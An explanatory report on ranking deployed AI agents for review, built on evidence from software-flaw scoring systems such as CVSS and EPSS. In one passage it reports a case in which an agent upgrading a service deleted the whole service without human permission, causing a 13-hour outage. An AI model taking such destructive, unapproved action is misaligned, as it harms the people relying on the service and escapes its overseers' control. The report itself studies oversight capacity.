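# Risk scoring for deciding which deployed AI agents to review first

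## Why deployed agents have to be ranked for review

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks by acting on other systems, such as answering email, changing database records, running code or placing orders. Many organisations install agents faster than their staff can examine them, so they have to choose which to review first. One way is risk scoring, in which someone gives each agent a number or a class based on facts that are easy to collect, and reviewers start with the agents rated riskiest. Triage is deciding the order in which cases get limited attention, and the review budget is the number of cases or hours that reviewers can handle in a period.

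Security teams have ranked flaws in ordinary software this way for about two decades, and much of the hard evidence on how well ranking works comes from their records.

### What a deployment is and what a review takes

The unit to rank is the deployment, which is one agent installed for one purpose, with its model, tools, permissions, data and human supervision. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a risk framework from Singapore's government technology agency, divides an agent into its language model, instructions, tools and memory, and adds the access controls and monitoring around it. Changing any of the other parts can change the risk even if the model stays the same. For example, one model might summarise meeting notes in one department and issue refunds in another. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for organisations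 adopting agents, therefore ties each written authorisation to one workflow, so an agent used in two workflows needs two authorisations. If several agents work under a coordinating agent, the playbook treats the whole group as a single deployment.

Scrutiny, or review, means examination beyond what every deployment gets. It may be an audit of permissions, a reading of the logs, or adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave. The playbook gives a fair idea of how much work a thorough review takes. The owner describes the workflow, the systems and classes of data involved and the jurisdictions, then lists which actions the agent may take freely, which it may take only under certain conditions and which it may never take. Engineers show how they enforce those limits. Subject specialists define acceptable performance, and risk, compliance and legal staff approve the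 result. Much of this has to happen again when the agent's capability, access or setting changes materially.

US Defense Department staff built more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks with a tool based on Google's Gemini, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). By June, the department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2026) put the total at "hundreds of thousands" within the platform's first six months. If each review took one person two working days, which seems low for a process with that many signatures, reviewing the first 103,000 agents alone would take more than 900 person-years.

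Most of them surely don't deserve two days. The 103,000 agents had logged about 1.1 million sessions between them, or roughly 11 each, and some of the most popular ones draft routine staff documents that a person is supposed to check. The department's security authorisation, as Breaking Defense describes it, covers the agents collectively. People to look more closely are scarce: the Pentagon office responsible since 2022 for overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, a report on a finding by Congress's audit agency. (The department also has a separate test and evaluation team, so those three people are not its whole capacity.)

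Counts of reviews are harder to find than counts of agents, but surveys of companies give an indirect picture. ASIS International's *From Data Theft Security Control Doubts* summarises a Ponemon Institute survey in which 38% of respondents said their organisations had adopted agents fully or partly, and 43% said their organisation lacked the proper risk and security controls for them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that 82% of enterprises had agents they did not know about, which nobody can review. It also found that 53% let agents run on their own for low-risk tasks and keep human review for higher-risk actions, which already depends on someone having sorted the tasks correctly.

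Khoo and colleagues accept in-depth, customised assessment of each system as an interim measure but call it "unsustainable in the long run". Making every review quicker is a poor alternative. The World Economic Forum warns that checkpoints turn into routine approvals when there are more actions than people can carefully review, and that tired supervisors increasingly defer to the agent. The warning is about people who approve an agent's individual actions, but someone clearing 40 deployments a day would probably do no better.

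### Patching as the measured parallel

The closest well-measured comparison to reviewing agents is patching, or installing fixes for known software flaws. Publicly catalogued flaws, each with its own identifier, are called CVEs. The monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) add up to 14,287 new CVEs in 2020, 47,801 in 2025 and 109,348 in 2026 up to 5 December. November 2026 alone had more new CVEs than all of 2020.

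The causes of the growth changed during the year. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, traced most of the excess in the first four months to GitHub and the security company VulnCheck, which had begun to catalogue far more flaws, many of them already known. In September the count passed his revised forecast of 65,632 for the year. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that by November VulnCheck's Josh Bressers was attributing most of the surge to AI-assisted searching.

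Attackers exploit few of these flaws. VulnCheck puts the share at a steady 1.4% or so, according to Cornelißen. Google's threat analysts must be counting more narrowly. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that they counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, or about a quarter of one per cent of the flaws published. On either count, a team that fixed flaws in the order they arrived would spend nearly all of its time on flaws that no attacker would exploit.

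Teams can't fix everything. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 3* compared open flaws with those closed each month in about 300 organisations. A typical firm closed about one in 10. Firms with ten times as many open flaws closed about ten times as many, so bigger firms with bigger teams were no closer to clearing their backlogs. A later volume, *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 8*, used data from 500 firms and put the median at about 15% a month. Empirical Security's *Capacity is King* gives the spread in the same research as 6.6% for a low-capacity organisation and 27.1% for a high-capacity one.

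The same volume simulated how much firms would gain from choosing better which flaws to fix and from fixing more of them. Doing both, and fixing exploited flaws first, cut exploitability 29 times as much as patching at random. The simulation measured success by a statistical model's estimates of exploitation, not by actual attacks on those firms, so the exact multiple deserves some caution.

Recent figures suggest that organisations' capacity to fix security flaws is falling behind, even for the flaws that everyone agrees are urgent. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of flaws known to have been exploited. CyberScoop reported that, in Verizon's study of more than 13,000 organisations, they had fully fixed 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) was written for Qualys, a vendor that supplied some of Verizon's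 data and sells a remedy. It reports that 35% of instances in that data were still open four weeks after listing, up from 27%. Organisations had closed more instances than in any earlier year, but the number of instances had grown by 78%.

The US standards agency NIST, which adds technical detail to CVE entries, has run into the same limit. It processed a record of nearly 42,000 entries in 2025. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Changing CVE Enrichment for Vulnerability Database* (2026), it no longer tries to keep up with every entry and starts with the flaws on CISA's list.

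### The basic terms on one example

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 cases will lead to real harm if nobody steps in. Reviewers have time for 50, and nobody knows beforehand which 10 those are.

Severity is how bad the consequences would be if a case went wrong, regardless of how likely that is. An agent that can pay any supplier scores higher than one that formats slides. Likelihood is the probability of the harm within a stated period. Exposure, one of the things that raise likelihood, is how open a case is to whatever could trigger the harm. An agent that reads email from strangers is more exposed than one that reads only internal files. In software security, the standard severity score is CVSS, which runs from 0 to 10. The best-known estimate of likelihood is EPSS, a statistical model that predicts which flaws attackers will use in the next 30 days.

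Two measures describe how well a selection did. Coverage is the share of cases that mattered that the selection included. Efficiency is the share of selected cases that mattered. If 10 cases mattered and 6 of them were among the top 50 selected from a ranking, coverage is 60% and efficiency is 12%.

An efficiency figure means little unless we know how rare the bad cases are and how many reviews took place. Here, 44 of the 50 reviews found nothing, which gives an efficiency of 12%, but even a perfect ranking could reach only 20% because there are just 10 cases to find. Fifty cases drawn at random would contain 0.5 cases that mattered on average, and about six times in ten they would contain none. Doubling the staff and still drawing at random would raise the average to one.

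Raising one measure also tends to lower the other. If the team found time for 200 reviews and caught 9 of the 10, coverage would rise to 90% and efficiency would fall to 4.5%. Real patching shows a similar pattern. Organisations in Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 2* (2019) fixed 70% of the flaws with known exploits, at an efficiency below 20%.

### Harm averted per hour

Coverage and efficiency give equal weight to every case that matters and don't account for differences in review effort. Agent cases vary in both importance and the effort they take to review, so a better target is based on what an hour of review achieves.

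Let *p* be the probability that a deployment causes harm over the coming year if nobody reviews it, and *H* the size of that harm. The expected harm is then *p* × *H*. Let *r* be the chance that a review finds the cause and fixes it. After a review the expected harm falls to *p* × *H* × (1 − *r*), so the review has averted *p* × *H* × *r*. If it takes *c* hours, then

harm averted per hour = (*p* × *H* × *r*) / *c*

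Reviewers with a fixed number of hours should start with the deployment that has the highest value and work down. Moving an hour from a lower-value deployment to a higher-value one that is still waiting would avert more harm. The rule can fail at the end of the budget, when the next review would take longer than the hours left. Money is a convenient unit for *H*, but any common scale works because only the order matters.

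Two hypothetical agents show how far this can differ from ranking by risk. The first handles purchasing across several companies' systems, and its vendor won't release full logs. The second works on an internal helpdesk and has one permission that is clearly too broad.

| | Purchasing agent | Helpdesk agent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm in a year (*p*) | 10% | 5% |
| Size of the harm (*H*) | $1,000,000 | $400,000 |
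| Expected harm without review | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Chance that review finds and fixes the cause (*r*) | 20% | 80% |
| Hours of review (*c*) | 80 | 8 |
| Harm averted | $20,000 | $16,000 |
| Harm averted per hour | $250 | $2,000 |

The helpdesk agent should be reviewed first, even though the purchasing agent carries five times the risk. If there are ten helpdesk agents like this one, spending 80 hours reviewing them averts $160,000 of expected harm, compared with $20,000 for spending the same time on the purchasing agent.

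The purchasing agent still needs prompt attention. If someone could cap its spending in two hours and so halve the expected harm, that step would avert $25,000 of expected harm for each hour of work and go to the top of the list. When reviewers can't easily understand a dangerous deployment, it is often better to restrict it than to investigate it at length.

A score built only from probability and severity measures *p* × *H*. It ranks deployments correctly when *r* and *c* are about the same for all of them, but it can mislead badly when they aren't. The formula also treats deployments as independent, though real ones often aren't. The World Economic Forum points out that many agents in an organisation may share one underlying model, so a weakness in it can spread to all of them at once. A review that finds a shared cause should get credit for the harm it averts across all the affected deployments.

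### Where the parallel with patching is weak

A CVE is a flaw that someone has already found, and the software's maker has usually published a fix, so *r* is close to 1 once a team decides to act. Patching costs vary, especially on systems that can't easily go offline, but the work is known in advance. Ranking patches by *p* × *H* therefore gives nearly the right order. An agent's reviewer, by contrast, starts without a known flaw, may find nothing, and may find a problem that nobody knows how to fix. Evidence that a score picks the right flaws to patch therefore applies only to the *p* × *H* part of ranking agents.

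Shared identifiers also made it possible to test the scores. Thousands of firms run the same flawed program under the same CVE number, so an attack on one is evidence about the risk to the others, and these observations can be pooled. An agent deployment is close to unique, because its permissions, data and supervision belong to one organisation. A good deal of what can go wrong with an agent is configuration, and CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, notes that misconfigurations never receive CVE numbers even in ordinary software. Similarly, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), many of the flaws in small one-off applications that people generate with AI will never enter any registry.

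Agents also change after the review. A new model version, a new tool connection or a wider set of users can make last month's assessment wrong, which is why the World Economic Forum wants authorisation renewed on a schedule and after material changes. Some deployments become more important without any formal change, such as when a tool that one employee built for private use spreads to other teams. Unlike an agent, the flaw recorded in a CVE stays as catalogued, although the likelihood that attackers will use it changes over time.

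The last difference is that *p* has to include failures that no attacker causes, whereas exploit likelihood only forecasts what attackers will do. Khoo and colleagues list three ways an agentic system can fail: the agent itself can fail through poor performance, unreliability or misalignment; its tools can malfunction; or someone outside can manipulate it. Only the last necessarily involves an adversary. Breaking Defense recounts a reported case at Amazon Web Services that involved no attack. An agent called Kiro, set to upgrade a software service, deleted the whole service in order to rebuild it. It needed no human permission, and the outage lasted 13 hours. An agent that no outsider can reach would rank low on any measure of exposure to attack, but could still do the same.

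## Severity scores and how well they rank software flaws

Organisations that rank software flaws have long started with severity, the *H* in *p* × *H*, which they measure with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A US government advisory council commissioned CVSS in 2003, and FIRST, an international association of security response teams, has maintained it since 2005. Version 4.0 came out in 2023, but version 3.1, from 2019, is easier to work through by hand and is the version researchers have examined most closely for agreement between assessors.

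### How a base score is built

The main output of CVSS is the base score, which describes a flaw without regard to who runs the software. An assessor picks one answer for each of eight metrics, and each answer except those for scope carries a number. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, a study for NIST by Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), lists the numbers for version 3.

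| Metric | What the assessor decides | Answers and values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How close the attacker must get | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether the attack needs preparation or extra knowledge | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker must already have | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
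| User interaction (UI) | Whether another person has to take part | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage can cross a security boundary | Unchanged or changed |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | How much of each the victim loses | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

The first four are the exploitability metrics, which describe how easy an attack is. The last three are the impact metrics. Scope decides which version of the formula applies. For unchanged scope, the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* gives:

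impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

base score = impact + exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

A flaw with no impact scores 0. If the scope changes, the impact formula gains a term raised to the 15th power, two of the privilege values go up, and the final sum grows by 8%. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 count as Low, 4.0 to 6.9 as Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as High, and 9.0 or above as Critical.

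The odd constants come from fitting the equation to expert opinion about severity rather than to records of attacks. According to Mell and colleagues, the experts who maintain CVSS labelled a set of real flaws by severity and then hired mathematicians to find an equation that would put each one in the right band. The mathematicians couldn't quite manage it, so the specification allows for an error of up to half a point.

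### One flaw scored by hand

CVE-2009-0658 is a flaw in Adobe Acrobat that lets an attacker run code on a computer when someone opens a malformed PDF. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked CVSS users to score this flaw and others.

The program that fails is on the victim's own machine and reads a file there, so the official guidance sets the attack vector to local, even if the PDF arrived by email. The attacker needs no special preparation and no account, which makes complexity low and privileges none. The victim has to open the file, so user interaction is required. Scope is unchanged. In the worst case the attacker can read, alter or disable everything on the machine, so all three impact metrics are high. Assessors write these choices as a vector string:

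CVSS:3.1/AV:L/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R/S:U/C:H/I:H/A:H

Impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or 5.87. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62, or 1.83. They add up to 7.71, which rounds up to 7.8, a High severity score.

If the assessor picks network as the attack vector because the PDF came over the internet, the score becomes 8.8. If the assessor also thinks the scope changes, the score becomes 9.6, which is rated Critical.

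CVSS version 3 has 2,592 possible vectors but only 101 possible scores. Mell and colleagues found that 66 vectors cover 90% of the flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). A cut-off therefore often falls among many flaws with the same score.

Version 4.0 dropped the scope metric. According to FIRST's summary of the changes in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*, assessors now separately rate the impact on the flawed system and on other systems. They also state whether the attack depends on particular conditions in the target, and whether the user must do something active or only be present. A new group of supplemental metrics, including safety, records facts that don't affect the score.

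### Whether high scores pick out the exploited flaws

The best-known test of CVSS as a guide to patching is Allodi and Massacci's *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (2014). They used the method that linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, in which researchers compare how many people smoked among those with the disease and among similar people who may not have it. Allodi and Massacci treated exploitation as the disease and a high CVSS score as the suspected risk factor. They concluded that fixing a flaw because of its high score was no better than picking flaws at random.

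*My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (Allodi and Massacci, 2013), an earlier version of the work, gives the full figures. The cases were 1,277 flaws that the antivirus company Symantec had seen attackers exploit. The researchers drew comparison flaws from the NVD (49,599 entries), a public archive of demonstration attacks, and a list of 114 flaws that black-market sellers had built into attack kits. They chose flaws with impact ratings similar to those of the exploited ones, and repeated the draw 400 times. A score of 6 or more counted as a positive test.

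| Source of the sampled flaws | Share exploited, score 6 or more | Share exploited, score below 6 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVD | 5.0% | 1.4% | 3.5 |
| Public demonstration attacks | 11.8% | 1.3% | 10.5 |
| Black-market attack kits | 81.7% | 20.0% | 61.7 |

The last column, which Allodi and Massacci call risk reduction, is a difference between two probabilities. The 3.5 in the first row therefore doesn't mean that patching by CVSS removes 3.5% of an organisation's risk. In relative terms, the higher-scored NVD flaws were more than three times as likely to be exploited as the lower-scored ones.

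Flaws that scored 6 or more made up 77% of the total in a typical NVD sample. Patching all of them would have caught 92% of the exploited flaws, compared with 77% if the same number had been patched at random. Efficiency, the share of patched flaws that were exploited, would have risen only from about 4.2% to 5%. A cut-off of 6 therefore does little to show which flaws to patch first. Some organisations work to even lower cut-offs. According to *Attack Potential in Impact and Complexity* (2018), the security standard for handling payment cards requires patching flaws that score 4 or more.

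There is a good case that the matched comparison understates how useful CVSS is. Allodi and Massacci matched flaws on impact, which is half of the score and was the informative half. Some 52% of the exploited flaws allowed a complete loss of both confidentiality and integrity, compared with 20% of all flaws in the NVD. The exploitability part, which is supposed to reflect ease of attack, hardly varied, with almost every flaw scoring between 8 and 10 whether or not it was exploited. Matching on impact therefore removed much of the score's useful information, but someone ranking a backlog would use the whole score.

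High scores look more useful in the raw counts. About 7,000 flaws, or 14% of the database, scored 9 or more, and they included 48% of the exploited ones. Efficiency, the share of selected flaws that were exploited, was close to 9%, more than three times the rate for random selection. But 21% of the exploited flaws scored below 6. The raw counts are also biased because Symantec mostly recorded attacks on software that its customers used, so part of the high scores' apparent success may only reflect which products have severe flaws.

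The results also changed a lot when the researchers changed the matching. Limiting the NVD sample to software that appeared in Symantec's records raised the difference to 8.5 points. Requiring each sampled flaw to match an exploited one on software made the difference negative, and in some versions the low-scored flaws were about 20 points more likely to be exploited. Allodi and Massacci distrusted the results from matching on software because their software labels were crude (a flaw in a shared browser engine, for example, affects several browsers). Overall, the results suggest that a very high score was modest evidence of exploitation, and a merely above-average score was little evidence of it.

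This evidence covers version 2 of CVSS and attacks common enough for an antivirus company to notice, which excludes most targeted attacks. Later papers add less evidence than the number of citations suggests. *Attack Potential in Impact and Complexity* repeats that scores correlate poorly with attacks, but its sources for this are the 2014 study and two others from 2013 and 2014. *A Historical and Statistical Study of the Software Vulnerability Landscape* (2021) found no statistical studies of version 3. The developers of EPSS, the model that predicts exploitation, have since compared version 3 scores with records of attacks.

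### How far assessors agree

A ranking also depends on different people giving the same flaw the same score. Wunder and colleagues tested this in the winter of 2020–21 with 196 people who used CVSS at work. Each scored four flaws with version 3.1.

For the Acrobat flaw, about 60% of participants chose local as the attack vector and 40% chose network. For a similar flaw in Google Chrome, where network is the correct answer, the split was 70% to 30%. Participants agreed even less on scope. For each of the five flaws where the researchers examined it, about 60% said unchanged and 40% said changed, and the agreement coefficient stayed below 0.1, where 1 is full agreement. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Attack vector and scope are the two choices that move the Acrobat flaw's score from 7.8 to 9.6.

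Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of their original flaws, mixed in with two new ones. The widely quoted result is that 68% of these participants changed the severity band of at least one flaw. Of the 118 individual repeat ratings, 51 (43%) changed band, which is still a lot for the same person looking at the same description.

Years of using CVSS and attendance at FIRST's training courses made no measurable difference to accuracy, though people who consulted the official documents while scoring did better. About 30% of participants had never read them. One participant admitted choosing physical access as the attack vector just to get the low score that seemed right.

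The researchers picked metrics that experts had called troublesome, so disagreement over an average metric is probably smaller. Two of the four flaws in the follow-up were missing precautions that some participants thought CVSS shouldn't score. People also scored alone in the survey, whereas 55% said that colleagues always or often review their scores at work. But an older study that Wunder and colleagues cite, which had 384 participants and chose flaws mostly at random, found that 38% of ratings differed in severity from those in the NVD. That much disagreement is enough to reorder the middle of a list, where most flaws are.

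### Who assigns the scores

Until recently the NVD provided a partial remedy. NIST's analysts added their own score to any supplied by the organisation that issued the CVE, which was often the maker of the flawed software. The analysts made mistakes too, but readers could compare products using scores from one team with one set of habits.

NIST ended that arrangement on 15 April 2026, when it stopped adding detail to every entry. The Hacker News (2026) quotes the agency as blaming a 263% rise in submissions between 2020 and 2025. NIST now gives priority to flaws on CISA's list, flaws in software that federal agencies use, and flaws in software classed as critical. It still lists the rest but marks them "Not Scheduled", and MeriTalk reports that it gives them no severity score. The security newsletter Risky Bulletin (2026) reports that NIST will stop producing its own scores altogether and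 show the issuer's instead. The two accounts differ on whether priority flaws still get a NIST score, but for most flaws the main score is now the issuer's, if there is one.

A software maker knows its product better than an outside analyst does, and may well score it more accurately. But it also has reasons to prefer a low score, because a Critical flaw brings bad publicity and a score just under a customer's cut-off may spare the maker urgent patching and complaints. Risky Bulletin reports worries about manipulation but no measured cases. The change can matter even if no one cheats, since two answers on which honest professionals disagree can shift a flaw's score by 1.8 points. A maker can choose the lower reading each time and defend it.

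Older evidence gives less reason to worry about which source the scores come from. *A Historical and Statistical Study of the Software Vulnerability Landscape* cites a comparison of CVSS data across five databases and infers that the other databases would probably lead to the same conclusions as the NVD. However, most of those databases belonged to organisations that catalogued flaws in other people's software, and the comparison focused on CVSS versions 1 and 2.

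### Arithmetic on ordered categories

Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute argued in a 2018 white paper, summarised by Wunder and colleagues, that the CVSS formula itself had no empirical or theoretical justification. The security researcher Dave Aitel made the point more bluntly in a mailing-list post, *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, which likens the system to a buggy way of compressing complex judgements onto a number line.

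The answers are ordered categories. An attack over the network is easier to mount than a local one, and a local one is easier than one that needs physical access, but nobody has measured by how much. The formula multiplies the answers, which requires exact distances between them, and its values make the step from local to physical five times as large as the step from adjacent network to local. Other values in the same order would produce a different ranking.

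A flaw that lets anyone on the internet read all of a server's data but change nothing scores 7.5, just below the Acrobat flaw's 7.8. Lowering the value for local from 0.55 to 0.40 would not change any expert judgement about the order, because local would still be harder than adjacent and easier than physical. But it would drop the Acrobat flaw to 7.3, below the server flaw.

Mell and colleagues, including Spring, gave the best reply. They asked 12 experts from the group that maintains CVSS to compare pairs of vectors, drawn from the 66 most common, and say which was more severe and whether the gap was large. They merged the answers using a voting procedure, then looked for the set of scores closest to the official ones that would fit the merged judgements perfectly. The official scores differed from these scores by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most. So the formula reproduces its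 maintainers' opinions quite closely despite its strange construction, and people can use it as a lookup table even if they don't think the arithmetic is justified. The answers people choose when scoring a flaw cause much more error than the equation does.

The study compared the scores with opinions about severity, not with attacks or losses. It also doesn't justify further arithmetic on the scores. Someone who uses a CVSS score as *H* and multiplies it by a probability assumes that a flaw rated 8 does twice the harm of a flaw rated 4, but the maintainers didn't design the scale to have that property. Averaging the scores of all the flaws in a department has a similar problem.

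Version 4.0 dropped the weighted formula. It sorts vectors into groups, ranks the groups using experts' comparisons, and interpolates within them, which meets part of the objection. By then the Carnegie Mellon group had moved further away from numbers by developing SSVC, a decision tree that outputs an action. In *Time to Change the CVSS?*, Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2021) criticised CVSS for ignoring context and danger to human life, such as when the flaw is in a medical device.

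### Severity scores used as risk scores

Defenders of CVSS say that much of this criticism is misdirected. The base score measures severity, and FIRST's user guide (2023) states that it does not measure risk. In *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, a reply written in a personal capacity, Bruce (2019), a member of Intel's product security team, blamed organisations that use the score in isolation when it is only one element of their risk. On this view, Allodi and Massacci's finding that a severity score predicts exploitation poorly does not count against the score, because it was never meant to predict exploitation.

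CVSS can record the missing information in its threat and environmental metrics. Threat metrics, which earlier versions called temporal, record whether attack code exists or attacks are under way. Environmental metrics record how much the affected system matters to its owner and what protections surround it. Version 4.0 introduced labels for the combinations, such as CVSS-B for the base score alone and CVSS-BTE for a score that includes both additions. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends using the threat and environmental metrics.

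Many people who use CVSS don't use its optional scores. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 55% used an optional score at work, while 70% wanted to adjust the base score with at least one. 59% used CVSS to prioritise flaws, and 56% used it in risk assessments. The security company Rapid7 (2023) wrote that only the base group had been in practical use before version 4.0. The survey probably overstates use among organisations at large, since people who volunteer for a half-hour questionnaire about CVSS are likely to be more interested in it than most. Respondents who said they use the optional scores also may not apply them to every flaw.

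The reasons are mostly practical. The NVD publishes only base metrics, because nobody outside an organisation can fill in its environmental ones. Rapid7 notes that these take time to fill in. A Qualys researcher quoted by SC Media said that using version 4.0 well requires threat intelligence and an up-to-date database of the organisation's systems. Without these, the metrics keep their default values, which FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification sets to the highest severity. A flaw then gets the same score on a forgotten test machine as on the payroll server.

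## Predicting which flaws will be exploited

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates *p*, the other factor in *p* × *H*. Each day it estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit each CVE in the next 30 days. FIRST, which also maintains CVSS, publishes the scores for free. The scores don't account for how much damage an attack would do or whether a given organisation runs the software.

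### What the model learns from

The model links facts about flaws to records of attacks. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account, which is of version 3. That version had 1,477 inputs for each flaw, and more than two-thirds of them recorded which company makes the affected software. Others covered the type of programming error, keywords from the description, the CVSS answers, the flaw's age, and how often people had mentioned it on Twitter. A few recorded whether exploit code (a program that carries out the attack) was public, whether security testing tools checked for the flaw, and whether it was on CISA's list of exploited flaws.

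The attack records came from four organisations that run networks of intrusion detectors and decoy machines. Each record gives a CVE and a day on which a sensor detected an attempt to exploit it. Between July 2016 and December 2022 there were 6.4 million of these records, covering 12,243 flaws, or 6.4% of all those published. An attempt counts even if it fails or the target doesn't have the flaw, which probably explains much of the gap between 6.4% and VulnCheck's 1.4%. It also means that a score of 90% is the forecast chance that somebody, somewhere, will try the flaw, rather than the chance that any particular organisation will be attacked.

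Most of the sensors detect only attacks that match an existing detection rule, and they sit mainly at the edge of internet-facing networks. They are less likely to detect attacks on medical devices or industrial equipment, or attacks that begin on the victim's own machine. They also can't distinguish criminals from researchers, though Jacobs and colleagues doubt that researchers account for much of the activity. CERT/CC adds that even members of the EPSS working group can't inspect how the model works, and that the companies donating the data could stop at any time.

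A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the event happens. For example, attackers should try about 10% of the flaws that score 10%. Jacobs and colleagues compared version 3's scores with a month of later attacks and found a close match. They also report a Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, of 0.0162, where 0 is perfect. This is less impressive than it looks because exploitation is rare, and giving every flaw the same 4% probability would have scored about 0.04.

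Calibrated probabilities allow arithmetic that CVSS scores don't. If 20 flaws each have a 5% chance that attackers will try to exploit them, and the chances are independent, the chance that attackers will try to exploit at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

### Five versions

The first version was small enough for a spreadsheet. It predicted whether attackers would exploit a flaw within 12 months of publication, using 16 inputs. Jacobs and Roytman, in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, a set of conference slides, gave the whole formula. Seven of its terms are enough to see how it works:

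log-odds = −6.18 + 2.44 (Microsoft) + 2.00 (ready-to-use attack code) + 1.50 (demonstration code) + 1.01 × ln(references + 1) + 0.57 (code execution) + 0.23 (remote) − 1.92 (Apple) + nine other terms

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

A flaw in Microsoft software that lets a remote attacker run code, with four references in its catalogue entry, has a 21% predicted probability of being exploited. That rises to 55% if someone publishes demonstration code. The same flaw in Apple software gets 1.5%, even with demonstration code. The Apple figure is low because the sensors had rarely recorded attacks on Apple's flaws, though they may have missed some.

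| Version | First scores | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early 2021 | 16 inputs, forecast for the first 12 months |
| 2 | Early 2022 | 1,164 inputs, machine learning, forecast for the next 30 days |
| 3 | March 2023 | 1,477 inputs, more sources of attack records |
| 4 | March 2025 | Records of malware and of attacks detected on individual machines |
| 5 | June 2026 | Better recognition of exploit code, recalibrated probabilities |

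Users prompted the shorter forecast because they plan their patching a month at a time. After the move to a large central model, organisations could no longer use the system to score flaws outside the public catalogue.

The developers compare versions using the area under the precision–recall curve. This is roughly the average of the efficiencies calculated at each exploited flaw, counting from the top of the ranking. If the only two exploited flaws are in first and fourth place, the efficiencies are 100% and 50%, and the score is 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the same as the share of flaws that attackers exploit.

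Jacobs and colleagues trained version 3 on data up to October 2022, scored all published flaws on 1 December, and checked the scores against the next 30 days of attacks. Version 3 reached 0.779, compared with 0.429 for version 2 and 0.300 for version 1. CVSS version 3 base scores reached 0.051, barely better than the about 0.04 expected from random order.

The difference in workload was just as large. Patching every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have covered 82% of the exploited flaws, but would have meant patching 110,000 flaws, or 58% of the catalogue. EPSS reached the same coverage with fewer than 14,000. A stricter EPSS cut-off of 36% selected 3.5% of the catalogue, with 68% coverage and 79% efficiency. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports a similar reduction for version 4. At about 75% coverage, the share of flaws to patch was 51% under CVSS and 6% under EPSS.

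EPSS version 5 came out on 15 June 2026. On data from 4 May, it scored 0.633, 23% higher than version 4's 0.514, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*. The post describes the measure only loosely, but a random guess scores 0.025 and a perfect model scores 1, which is consistent with the area under the precision–recall curve. Empirical Security helps build EPSS and sells support for it, so the test was not independent. Neither score is comparable with version 3's 0.779, because the attack records and the share of exploited flaws had changed since 2022.

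All these tests cover the whole catalogue, which makes them easier than they look. Nearly 8,000 flaws had recorded attacks in December 2022 alone, and only 12,243 had any in six and a half years, so attackers evidently keep going back to the same flaws. A model can therefore score well by recognising flaws that have been attacked before. That is useful to a team with a large backlog, but a good score is weaker evidence that the model can predict attacks on flaws published last month.

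### A comparison at a fixed budget

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, tested EPSS and CVSS on new flaws only. They used archives to reconstruct what a team could have seen 30 days after each flaw's publication. They dropped flaws that CISA had already listed as exploited, ranked the rest by each score, and selected the top 5%. A selection counted as correct if CISA listed the flaw within the following 180 days. They tested two groups of flaws, one from 17 March to 31 December 2025 and the other from the first three months of 2026. All the EPSS scores were from version 4.

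| | 2025 group | Early 2026 group |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws to rank | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Places (5%) | 1,919 | 758 |
| Flaws that CISA later listed | 40 | 11 |
| Expected catch from random selection | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Caught by CVSS (range across tie-breaks) | 5 (3 to 9) | 4 (1 to 5) |
| Caught by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Missed by both | 21 | 6 |

In the 2025 group, EPSS caught eight times as many of the flaws later added to CISA's list as random selection would have, and CVSS caught two and a half times as many. Very few of the flaws that either system selected were added to the list. The share for EPSS was 0.83%, but only 40 flaws in the group were added, so a perfect selection of the same size would have reached only 2.1%.

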